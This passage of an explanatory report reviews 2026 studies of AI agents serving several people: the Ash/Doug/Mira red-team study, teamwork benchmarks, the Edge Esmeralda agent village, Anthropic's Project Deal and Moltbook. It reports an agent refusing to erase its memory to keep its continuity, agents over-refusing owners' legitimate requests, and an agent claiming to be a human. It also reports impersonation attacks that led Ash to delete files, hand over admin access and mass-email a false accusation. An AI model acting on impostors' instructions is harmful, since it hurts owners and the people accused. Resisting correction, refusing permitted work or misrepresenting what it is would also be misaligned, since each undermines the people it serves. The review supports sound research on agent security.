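Shapira and colleagues interpret Ash's refusal to erase its memory as a firmer boundary, with Ash willing to give up its place on the server but not its continuity. This is doubtful, because a few days later Ash deleted all its memory and personality files when it believed that Chris was asking. The earlier request may have failed because it came from the wrong person, or because of how the conversation had gone.

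### The same false name in two channels

A researcher had been asking the agent Ash for sensitive information. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and told him to go through its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused.

He then opened a private channel with Ash under the false name. The new session didn't include the earlier conversation or Ash's suspicions, and this time Ash accepted the name without checking the number. Ash deleted its files and let him change its name and reassign administrative access.

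Ash could check the account number, since it had just done so. The suspicious conversation had probably prompted that check, but the harness didn't carry the conversation into the new channel. Keeping channels separate normally protects people's privacy, but here it let an impostor start over.

After the main two weeks, Shapira used the same method to test whether Ash would spread accusations about a person. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that someone named Haman Harasha was threatening Chris and other Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The accused was fictional, and the name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people, and tried to post on Moltbook, where its account was suspended. Within minutes, several people in the study were asking Shapira about the message.

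Even if Chris had really sent the message, Ash would have had reason to hesitate, because an owner's authority over an agent doesn't make his claims about other people true. Ash passed those claims on without looking for other evidence.

### Agents that taught and warned each other

The agents could also help one another. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug first gave Mira the command that worked on Doug's machine, but Mira got a 1.9-kilobyte file, which it recognised as too small to be a paper. The website had sent a CAPTCHA instead. Mira's machine also lacked the web browser Doug had assumed it would have.

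Mira reported what it had tried and the results, so Doug could offer alternatives. Doug suggested asking their owner, Andy, for the file, using a different address for the same website, or installing a browser, and it posted the details of its own browser set-up. The different address worked. The two agents ran the same model on different machines, and they solved the problem by comparing those machines. A human set the task, so the agents were cooperating on request, but nobody told them how to diagnose the fault.

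The agents Doug and Mira cooperated again, with less prompting, after Shapira had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. Andy reminded both agents to check their email, and each then posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was following the same pattern with both of them, starting with a research conversation and moving on to their files. Mira explained why it had trusted Shapira, asked Andy for guidance, and said it would refuse such requests in future.

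No researcher had asked for this exchange, which makes it one of the better examples of emergent cooperation in the study. But its effect may not have lasted, because Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. They also ask whether an agent should be able to change another agent's policy without its owner's approval. The warning in this exchange was sound, but the later message about Haman, which relied on the same willingness to share warnings, was false.

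Agreement between two agents can also look like stronger evidence than it is. A researcher posing as Andy emailed Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the email, asked the person using Andy's Discord account whether he was really Andy, and congratulated each other when he said yes. They were right, but a thief using the account would have given the same answer. If two independent checks each failed one time in ten, both would fail only one time in a hundred. Doug and Mira relied on the same account, so a single theft would have fooled them both. They also turned down every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his account might have had no way to convince them.

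Doug and Mira had the same owner, so neither their lesson nor their warning shows how agents with different owners would cooperate. In the study's closest example, which is less encouraging, a non-owner persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server, kept the ability to edit it, and later added instructions. Ash followed them about half the time at first, and every time after he reworded them. It removed several people from the server, including Shapira. Without being told to, it also shared the document with Jarvis, whose owner in the experiment was a fictional man named Danny.

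### Asking for instructions, but from whom

In this study, a person's message set off nearly every dramatic action, although stories about agents that wipe files and denounce people suggest machines pursuing their own plans. The agents seldom used their heartbeats to start anything and preferred to ask for instructions. Even Doug's warning to Mira began with a reminder from Andy.

Shapira and colleagues rate their agents' abilities on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, an agent can carry out a well-defined part of a task. At level 3, it also recognises when something is beyond its competence and hands over to a human. They place their agents' understanding at level 2, although the agents were allowed to take actions that suit level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions.

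Asking for instructions makes an agent safer only if the person it asks is entitled to give them. In the study, agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is merely talking to, and who else its actions might affect.

### What an agent would need

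Impersonation has the simplest remedy. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord number into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every new channel. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that a personal agent in real group chats stopped an impostor only because it compared the message's metadata with the claimed identity. These checks are harder when an owner also uses email and other services, and they fail if someone steals the account. They are more dependable if the harness makes them before the model reads anything. OpenClaw recommends deciding who can reach the agent, then limiting what it can do, and assuming throughout that people can manipulate the model.

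Verifying identity wouldn't have protected Chris's email client, because Shapira used her own name. The agent also needs to know what each person may ask for, which *Voice Agents* (2026) treats as a separate judgement from recognising the speaker. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice assistants, provides a rule for requests that involve something another person controls. The assistant should comply if that person has approved the request, refuse if they have rejected it, and ask them if they are undecided. Under this rule, Ash would have asked Chris before resetting anything.

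Ranking speakers with the owner at the top would have given the same result, but ranking isn't always right. The researcher whose name Ash had published had a fair claim to have the name removed, whatever Chris thought, though he had no comparable claim over the rest of Ash's memory or Ash's place on the server.

Ash also needed a way to stop replying that didn't depend on keeping a promise. The harness could let an agent block a person or channel until the agent's owner lifts the block. That would have made Ash's first announcement true, but it would also have let a persuasive stranger talk the agent into blocking everyone else. Notifying the owner of each block would make this safer.

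Finally, an agent that becomes suspicious of an account in one channel has to stay suspicious of it in the others. The harness could attach a warning to the account's permanent number and show it to the model wherever that account appears. But a mistaken or malicious warning would also follow an innocent person into every channel. *Voice Agents* recommends that each of an agent's memory records include its source and time, and that there be a way to correct or delete it, which would at least let somebody remove a false warning.

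### Tests on ordinary teamwork

Agents struggle to serve several people even when nobody is trying to trick them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on office tasks with simulated coworkers. One task was to arrange a meeting among people with different free times. When a single organiser answered for everybody, using the same calendars, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested this way. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people.

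In another task, colleagues with authority levels from 1 to 10 gave conflicting instructions, and the agent had to carry out the right ones. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, with a procedure for settling conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o mini. Removing the lower-ranked requests before the model saw them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the filter also removed useful context. So giving a model everyone's exact rank doesn't reliably lead to the right action, at least in these models, none of which is among the newest in the study.

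Rank can also be the wrong thing to track. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give the example of an agent that promises Alice to book a meeting room once the agenda is final. A colleague then tells it not to bother. By their rule, the colleague's seniority is irrelevant:

people who may cancel = the person promised + anyone that person names + anyone the operator's policy allows

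So Alice's manager is not on the list unless she adds him or the policy includes him. The researchers ran six models through scripted team chats, varying who cancelled and how. In some chats, Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all. The table compares runs with no stated policy to runs with a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel.

| Model | Acted although the requester had cancelled: no policy → policy | Obeyed a colleague who revived a cancelled request | Overall accuracy |
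|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% → 75% | 94% → 89% | 32% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% → 0% | 72% → 11% | 35% → 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% → 47% | 100% → 94% | 36% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 22% | 67% → 44% | 25% → 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% → 36% | 72% → 44% | 29% → 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 50% → 81% |

The smallest Qwen model typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room a few turns later. Larger models kept track of the cancellation, but they accepted cancellations from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task in 89% of runs when a colleague directly told it to cancel, compared with 31% when nobody had cancelled. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 83% and 17%. The policy largely corrected this in both models, which began asking the requester instead.

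A policy can't help a model that has lost track of whether a promise still stands, so Wei and colleagues had agents keep a ledger of their commitments. Four of the five models tested with the ledger stopped carrying out cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna reached 49% accuracy with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger. However, nobody in these chats impersonated another speaker. An agent that mistook an impostor for Alice could record the impostor's cancellation in the ledger as genuine.

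More caution can also lead agents to refuse legitimate requests. In a test of access to confidential records, which included attempts at deception, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 99.9 out of 100 for protecting information but only 60.4 for serving people entitled to it. Li and Shi found that 3 of 13 models refused so much that they failed their own owners' reasonable requests. When they tried to improve loyalty through prompts and further training, either leaks fell and refusals rose, or the reverse. They argue that this trade-off is structural. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers, so the company has an interest in how people view the problem. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for service in the confidential-records test, which suggests that the trade-off is at least less severe on simpler tasks.

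## Personal agents acting for people in one community

A designer can give each person their own agent instead of making one agent weigh the wishes of everybody in a channel. The agent learns what its owner wants, talks to other people's agents, and brings back proposals that the owner can accept or refuse. It has only one person to serve, but it may still reveal something that person wanted kept private.

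Two trials have tested personal agents with real people. At a temporary village in California, agents looked for people their owners might want to meet. In a marketplace among Anthropic's employees, agents bought and sold belongings for their owners, who had no chance to approve the deals first.

### A village of 239 agents

Edge Esmeralda took place in Healdsburg, California, from 30 May to 27 June 2026. Edge Esmeralda (2026) expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any one time. The organiser, Edge City, and Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, offered a personal agent to everyone staying for more than a day. They called the project the Agent Village. It is unrelated to AI Digest's AI Village. The main account is *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, by three people who led the project, Kosters, Law and Vendrov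 (2026).

By the last day there were 239 agents. Their owners had sent them 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, about 3.6 million for every message from an owner. Most of those tokens presumably came from rereading context, running scheduled tasks and doing work for other agents.

The agents ran on Hermes, an open-source framework similar to OpenClaw, and people talked to them through the chat service Telegram. An agent could search the village's calendar, directory and wiki, and look up ideas from talks given there. It could recommend events, book a place and negotiate with other agents. Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), a set of slides for new users, promised that private chats would stay private and that agents would ask before booking anything or sharing a profile. Each agent came with $25 of credit for using language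 models.

At first, people mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was. The agents had trouble learning what their owners cared about, because people gave limited answers to the set-up questions. In the second week, the organisers suggested that residents ask their usual chatbot to write down what it knew about them. Residents could then delete anything they didn't want to share and give the rest to their village agent.

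### From a stated need to a conversation

On 8 June, Vendrov overheard one resident tell another, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), the first resident needed help with design, and the other was good at it. Huxiu takes Hermes for the name of that resident's agent, though it was the software nearly everyone used, so its other details may also be unreliable. If it is right about the design work, the introduction would have gone through these steps:

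1. The resident tells the agent about the need, and the agent stores it as a standing request.
2. Index Network, the company that ran the matching service, compares the request with other residents' profiles and requests.
3. The two residents' agents negotiate on Index's platform. Each can explain why the match is relevant, ask a question, demand evidence, suggest a better reason to meet, reject the match or accept it.
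4. If both agents accept, the two people receive the suggestion.
5. If both people say yes, they start chatting.

The negotiations were short. Of 11,593 sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges, and the median session that led to an accepted connection lasted 4.9 seconds. The people took much longer, with a median of 20 hours from the discovery of a match to both of them saying yes.

Some owners also told their agents how to negotiate. About twenty wrote explicit policies, which the organisers hadn't suggested.

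Another resident told an agent that they would love to organise a trip to the coast, an hour's drive away, which meant sharing cars. There was no formal match, but the agent mentioned the idea to other residents' agents in one-to-one chats. Someone who heard about it from their own agent then created a group and announced it in the village's ordinary Telegram chat. Huxiu reports that the trip took place, while Kosters and colleagues mention only the group.

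### What the 147 acceptances mean

Index's totals for the month were:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that people gave their agents | 505 | – |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 | About 19 per request |
| Introductions proposed to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Introductions accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

The first search was very loose. A group of 239 people contains 28,441 pairs, and the service considered about a third of them if every possible connection joined a different pair. The next stage removed 94% of the possible connections before anyone saw them. People then accepted about one proposal in four, and about 1.5% of the possible connections led to a chat.

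"Accepted" means the people involved started chatting. Huxiu's summary reports the 147 acceptances as 147 face-to-face meetings, but the organisers don't claim this. Some of these people may never have met, and others might have met without an introduction, since they were eating together and going to the same talks. One of Cosmos Institute's questions for a future trial is whether the introductions lead to useful relationships or collaborations.

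The original plan would have provided more evidence, because it included surveys at the start and end. It also included a prediction that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with idle ones. The organisers' July account doesn't include that comparison. Even if it did, any difference may arise because sociable people use their agents more. Index could better measure the effect of introductions by withholding some approved ones at random and counting how many of those pairs started talking anyway.

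### The forum and its constitution

A resident named Oshyan built Agent Commons, a public forum where agents could introduce themselves and reply to one another. The agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution", a charter they kept revising. It is unclear whether they did this spontaneously, as Huxiu says, because a person built the forum and Kosters and colleagues don't report what owners had told their agents to post. An agent would have written the same kind of post whether or not its owner had asked it to help with the charter.

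It wasn't always clear who was speaking, either. On 13 June, FollowtheFlowers replied to another agent's proposal for working together, and then Agent Plaza 03 added a comment. Huxiu reports that, according to account records, both replies came from one account. An agent could have switched names, or a person could have been running two characters. Either way, the number of names on the forum is a poor guide to the number of independent participants, and two names that agree may belong to the same participant.

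Five days later, an agent called PoolParty proposed making money from the forum by packaging discussions with their main ideas, the people involved and an estimate of how widely they might spread, then distributing them automatically. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a production line for content, and the argument went on for several rounds. Huxiu doesn't report whether PoolParty's owner had suggested the idea. The village attracts people who build technology products, so that is at least as likely as the agent coming up with it on its own.

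Invented personal details are easier to attribute to the agents, because their owners had no reason to ask for them. One early tester reported that the agent had "hallucinated an interesting summary about me". A likely cause, mentioned in the slides for new users, is that an agent researching a common name may find the wrong person. Agents also credited their owners with ideas the owners had never had. Such errors matter more here than in an ordinary chat, because other agents may rely on a false profile when they decide whom to introduce.

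### Spending money in other people's names

Agents also helped spend a community fund. Residents used them to create 82 "Sims", each with its own values and style of speaking, on a system called Simocracy. In each round, every Sim separately estimated how much additional good a proposal would do at different levels of funding. A Sim might, for example, value the first $200 for 3D-printer filament highly and the next $200 much less. A program combined the estimates and allocated $1,000 per round for ten rounds. The money went to filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets, among other things.

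People did not confirm the final allocation before Simocracy recorded it. One owner thought their Sim voted "pretty much how I would have", and another liked theirs but corrected one of its votes. Two comments are too few to judge how well 82 Sims represented their owners. Kosters and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their votes, even to an agent that represents them accurately, may read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and change their minds less often.

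### Agents that bargain without asking

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), owners left the final decision to their agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting their owners.

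The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods to exchange. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with her dog, which the colleague later did. During that negotiation, the colleague's agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was role-playing as a human chatting online.

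Anthropic also tested whether people got better deals when a stronger model represented them. It ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

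| Outcome for an owner | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Together, the two price effects mean that an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. This is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The price estimates use only completed deals, so some of the difference could come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than bargaining harder.

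Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't have a clear effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated both models' deals near the middle of the fairness scale, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This sample is too small to rule out a real preference, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant. But these people could compare their results from all four runs, so they could notice a loss of a few dollars more easily than a customer who sees only one agent's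 deals.

### Cheaper searches, busier people

The argument for personal agents is that people miss many useful arrangements because finding each other takes too much effort. The village's introductory slides give the example of three people who each want to start a legal clinic for renters and never find out about one another. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* bases the case for agents on how slowly people communicate, since they take in language at only about forty bits per second. Agents could compare thousands of wishes and leave people to discuss the promising ones. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost them nothing.

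Both trials support the claim that agents reduce the effort of searching. No resident could have checked 9,688 possible connections by hand, and employees got rid of belongings after one short interview. In Anthropic's survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though they were volunteers rating their own employer's product. Neither trial compared the agents with a noticeboard or a simple matching program, which might have produced many of the same introductions and sales.

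Easy searching also creates work. During the first week, residents' schedules overflowed, and after one talk four or five people messaged Vendrov asking to meet. Arranging the meetings became a burden. The agents also used up the village's shared supply of credits. An agent could serve its owner well and still add to the demands on everyone else's time and money.

### Privacy, inequality and the choice of whom to meet

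An agent needs personal information to make good matches. The village told residents in its slides that agents improved the more residents told them, but warned against mentioning passwords, health or money, because the messages went through outside companies' models and agents were "gullible". About 4% of the 505 requests, or roughly 20, concerned sensitive matters such as grief, identity or spiritual seeking. According to Huxiu, around 35 requests were about dating. Index offered an incognito mode for sensitive requests, but the organisers report no test of whether another agent could extract what a person wanted to hide. Anthropic's market wasn't a hard test either, since the traders were colleagues and the company hadn't made it especially competitive.

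Project Deal provides good evidence that unequal agents lead to unequal results, at least for these two models. Edge Esmeralda had similar inequalities. Technically skilled residents could connect an agent they already used, and a minority of residents wrote negotiation policies. Kosters and colleagues don't compare these residents' results with those of others, so nobody knows whether their advantages led to better introductions.

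A matching service could also narrow people's social lives by introducing them only to people the system predicts they will like. Index classified 67% of the connections that people sought as crossing backgrounds or social groups, which suggests otherwise. But this figure covers the connections people wanted, not the ones they made, and it comes from the company that did the matching. It also needs a baseline, because most random pairs in a village of strangers might cross social groups too.

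Every resident had a separate agent, but Index held the profiles and requests and searched for all the matches, so one company's service strongly influenced which introductions could happen. Residents at Edge Esmeralda could still meet anyone in the dinner line, but they had much less chance to learn about the roughly 9,100 possible connections that never became proposals. Index is now building an interface where people can see what their agents do for them.

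## Social networks made for agents

Moltbook, a site that looks like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post there for other agents and people are only supposed to watch, whereas at Edge Esmeralda people could accept or refuse the introductions that agents brought them. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, apparently left the programming to his own OpenClaw agent (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*). Within days, Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Researchers have since tried to work out how much of the content the agents wrote on their own and whether they were responding to each other at all.

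### How an agent takes part

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs a file of instructions from the site, the agent registers, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The instructions tell the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. The agent then regularly downloads a second file from the site and follows it, which usually means checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Agents did this about every four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes. The instructions also urged agents to "be the friend who shows up", so agents that kept returning were following instructions.

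Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, and the feed ranks posts by score. But more than half of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to a checklist that told agents to comment but not to vote. Scores were easy to fake. In *Moltbook* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an agent called Shellraiser that declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents he thought were on the site. A cryptocurrency named after the agent soon began trading.

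People could write through an agent's account on Moltbook by telling the agent what to post, or by using its access key to post directly. For the first few days, they could also post as somebody else's agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The site went offline for about 44 hours in early February, and every agent needed new credentials afterwards.

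The exposed database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have registered. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 120,811 accounts that posted at least once in the first 40 days, and daily activity peaked at 33,790 accounts on 11 February. Of the accounts that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had become inactive by the last two days. The site attracted investor interest from Meta and was still online when Lewis checked it in July 2026.

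### A religion, a language and complaints about memory

On 29 January, an account posted that "The Church of Molt is open" and offered 63 seats for prophets. Other agents joined and wrote verses about a divine claw. The owner of the founding agent said that this religion, Crustafarianism, had organised itself while he slept. Alexander doubts this. Li found that the account that first posted about the religion did so at irregular times, which Li takes as a sign of human prompting. Nobody has published the agent's instructions. The owner could be telling the truth and still have caused this, for instance if he told the agent to start a religion and then went to bed.

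Some other cases have clearer origins. An account that appeared to belong to xAI's chatbot Grok posted a tender message about Musk. Grok's real X account had verified that account, but somebody later admitted to tricking Grok into doing so. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. An agent called eudaemon_0 alarmed people by campaigning for encrypted messages between agents, but its owner had built the messaging app it recommended.

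Talk of private languages is harder to trace to its source. An agent named void_watcher published a language called Moltspeak, which had one word for "I" meaning the agent's current session and another for a self reconstructed from a summary. The post explained the language publicly, so it was hardly private. When three agents commented, void_watcher posted three different and relevant replies within 1.1 seconds, about three minutes after the comments. As Lewis argues, nobody could have typed them that fast, so software almost certainly wrote them. The timing doesn't show whether the agent's owner had asked it for a language.

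The complaints about memory loss described a real limitation, because agents lose whatever their files and summaries leave out. Lewis found 858 posts and comments that mentioned the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced. But the agents' instructions also encouraged such talk. OpenClaw's personality template includes the line "You're becoming someone", and Li lists "AI/agent life" among the discussion topics Moltbook suggested. Lewis thinks the reflective tone comes more from the template than from the models' training data, since people arguing about philosophy online are usually more combative.

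### Estimating human influence from posting times

Li tried to measure human influence across the whole site. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each account:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval

If an agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours. The coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.2. Intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.4. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other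 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

The 54.8% is a poor estimate of how many accounts people were steering. Moltbook shortened the heartbeat interval during Li's two weeks of data, which would make even a fully automatic agent look irregular. An agent that posted at every check, with 10 intervals of four hours followed by 40 of half an hour, would have a CoV of about 1.2, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

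Automated accounts can also work in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study, counting comments as well as posts. They found irregular timing in 99 of them, although many typically acted more than once a minute. One performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Regular timing also doesn't rule out human influence, since an owner can write an agent's opinions into its instructions and let it post them on schedule.

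Li used the outage to check the method, but the results conflict. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li interprets as people returning first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% over the first few days and attributes this to automated agents returning first. Every owner had to restore access, so the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention.

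The evidence of coordinated commenting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up 32% of the comments Li had collected for the first part of the study. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One person or group probably ran all four. But Li's collection held only 11.6% of the comments made in those two weeks, so the four accounts' share of all comments on the site could have been much smaller.

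### Varied comments that ignored the post

In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) studied whether the comments were related to the posts, without examining who was behind the accounts. They combined three public collections covering 27 January to 17 February, with 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments from 22,651 agents.

The researchers first tested whether agents repeated themselves. They compressed pairs of comments by the same agent, since a second text adds little to the compressed size when it resembles the first. By this measure, 67.5% of agents with at least ten comments varied their writing a lot.

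To measure relevance, they removed common words such as "the" and compared the rest:

overlap = words found in both texts ÷ words found in either text

For example, if a post reads "My memory file loses details every session" and a comment reads "Copy your memory file before each session", three of their six distinct content words appear in both, so the overlap is 0.5. Shekkizhar and Earle then subtracted the comment's average overlap with ten random posts, because a comment made up of words common on Moltbook would overlap with almost any post. In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% overlapped no more with the post they appeared under than with random posts.

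This test misses relevant replies that use different words from the post, such as "The same thing happened to me yesterday", so the researchers also compared meanings with an embedding program. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were related in meaning. Those comments make up about 16% of the whole sample, which leaves about 40% that were unrelated to their post by either measure.

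Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 2,000 comments into categories:

| Category | Share of the 2,000 comments |
|---|---|
| Substantive | 13.2% |
| On-topic, but adding little | 11.5% |
| Generic praise or agreement | 8.2% |
| Self-promotion | 16.7% |
| Off-topic | 22.2% |
| Spam | 28.0% |

Shekkizhar and Earle chose 500 comments with high overlap, 1,000 with none and 500 that matched random posts better than their own, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole site. A random sample would probably have contained a somewhat different mix.

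An LLM judge (a language model that grades text) can also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 200 of the same comments and chose the same category as the first judge only 66.5% of the time. Some disagreement is expected, because an advertisement can be both spam and self-promotion. Both models come from one company and may make the same mistakes, and the study reports no human ratings to compare them with. A judge given only the post and one comment may also mark a reply to another commenter, or a joke from an earlier thread, as off-topic.

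Comments were more relevant when agents replied to each other. Only 27% of these replies shared no content words with the comment above them, but replies made up just 5% of all comments.

### Who answers whom

An agent can write relevant comments all day without forming a tie to anyone. Studies of the network therefore look at reciprocity, which counts how often a comment from one agent to another is matched by one in the other direction:

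reciprocity = 2 × pairs that commented on each other ÷ all one-way links

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 reciprocal pairs among 1,151,825 links, a reciprocity of 3.3%. They compare this with 22% on Twitter and 30 to 60% in other human communities. The Twitter figure counts accounts that follow each other, which takes much less effort than commenting, so the real difference may be smaller. Li found a reciprocity of 1.1%, though missing comments would have hidden some reciprocal pairs.

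Conversations were also short. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Moltbook's data service didn't return all the replies in deep threads, so these figures probably overstate how flat the conversations were. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) followed 223,316 messages and found that 9.4% received a reply within five minutes and 9.8% within an hour, so a message that wasn't answered quickly was very unlikely to be answered at all. The median reply took about 4.6 seconds.

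A few accounts and one community dominated Moltbook. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The community called "general" held 63% of all posts, and nearly two-thirds of those were automatic messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These messages made up about 40% of all posts and were not meant to start conversations, so they lower any average of how often posts received comments.

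Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every agent was linked to its own X account and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a biography, and one person could easily have opened many of them.

### How agents describe humans

The manifestos against humanity that made headlines in January were rare, but milder generalisations about people continued. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, searched more than a million posts from an archive exported on 9 April. They looked for sentences that made general claims about humans, such as "humans are" followed by a trait. This produced 17,343 candidates, which GPT-5.1 then sorted. It marked 5,248 as judgements of humans on one of four qualities:

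| Quality | Share of the 5,248 judgements | Negative share within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 78% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 62% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 76% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 49% |

The negative sentences about competence typically described people as too slow or inattentive to check an agent's work. Those about autonomy described people as predictable or trapped by algorithms.

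Another 5,695 sentences described humans without mainly judging them on these qualities, and 85% of them were neutral. The largest groups were about how people know and interpret things (1,791 sentences), their habits and culture (1,332), and their bodies, mortality and other basic facts of being human (941). Smaller groups were about motives (745), feelings (588) and people's roles in relation to others (275). The remaining 23 sentences were unclear.

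Most judgements were negative, but the four categories contain only about 3,800 negative sentences, or fewer than four per thousand posts. The search would have missed claims with unusual wording, and the categories don't separate an agent's own generalisations from those an owner requested.

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that insults spread. Of 36 posts that used words such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments using the same kind of word. Five of those commenters had not used such words before. This could be copying, but a commenter may also repeat an insult to object to it.

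### Agents that took up each other's ideas

Site-wide averages can hide a few agents that behave very differently. Lewis chose three of them to study from about 39,700 accounts: eudaemon_0, Ronin and void_watcher. All three posted too fast for a person to have typed everything. In eleven days, eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments, nearly half of them within five seconds of its previous post or comment.

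The best-documented borrowing was from AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, which introduced the Islamic ideas of *ikhlas* (acting sincerely) and *riya* (acting for show) on 29 January. Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using them to discuss whether an agent that rebuilds itself from files each session is only performing its own character.

AI-Noon also described *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine when deciding whether to trust a saying attributed to Muhammad. eudaemon_0 replied that a chain adds no corroboration if every narrator is the same scholar, and asked how agents trained on the same data could tell evidence from repetition. Other agents applied the idea to software, using the word to mean a record of who had written and checked a program. Lewis found the word in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts. Of these, 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0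 and only 34 mentioned AI-Noon, so the idea evidently spread mainly through eudaemon_0, the more popular agent.

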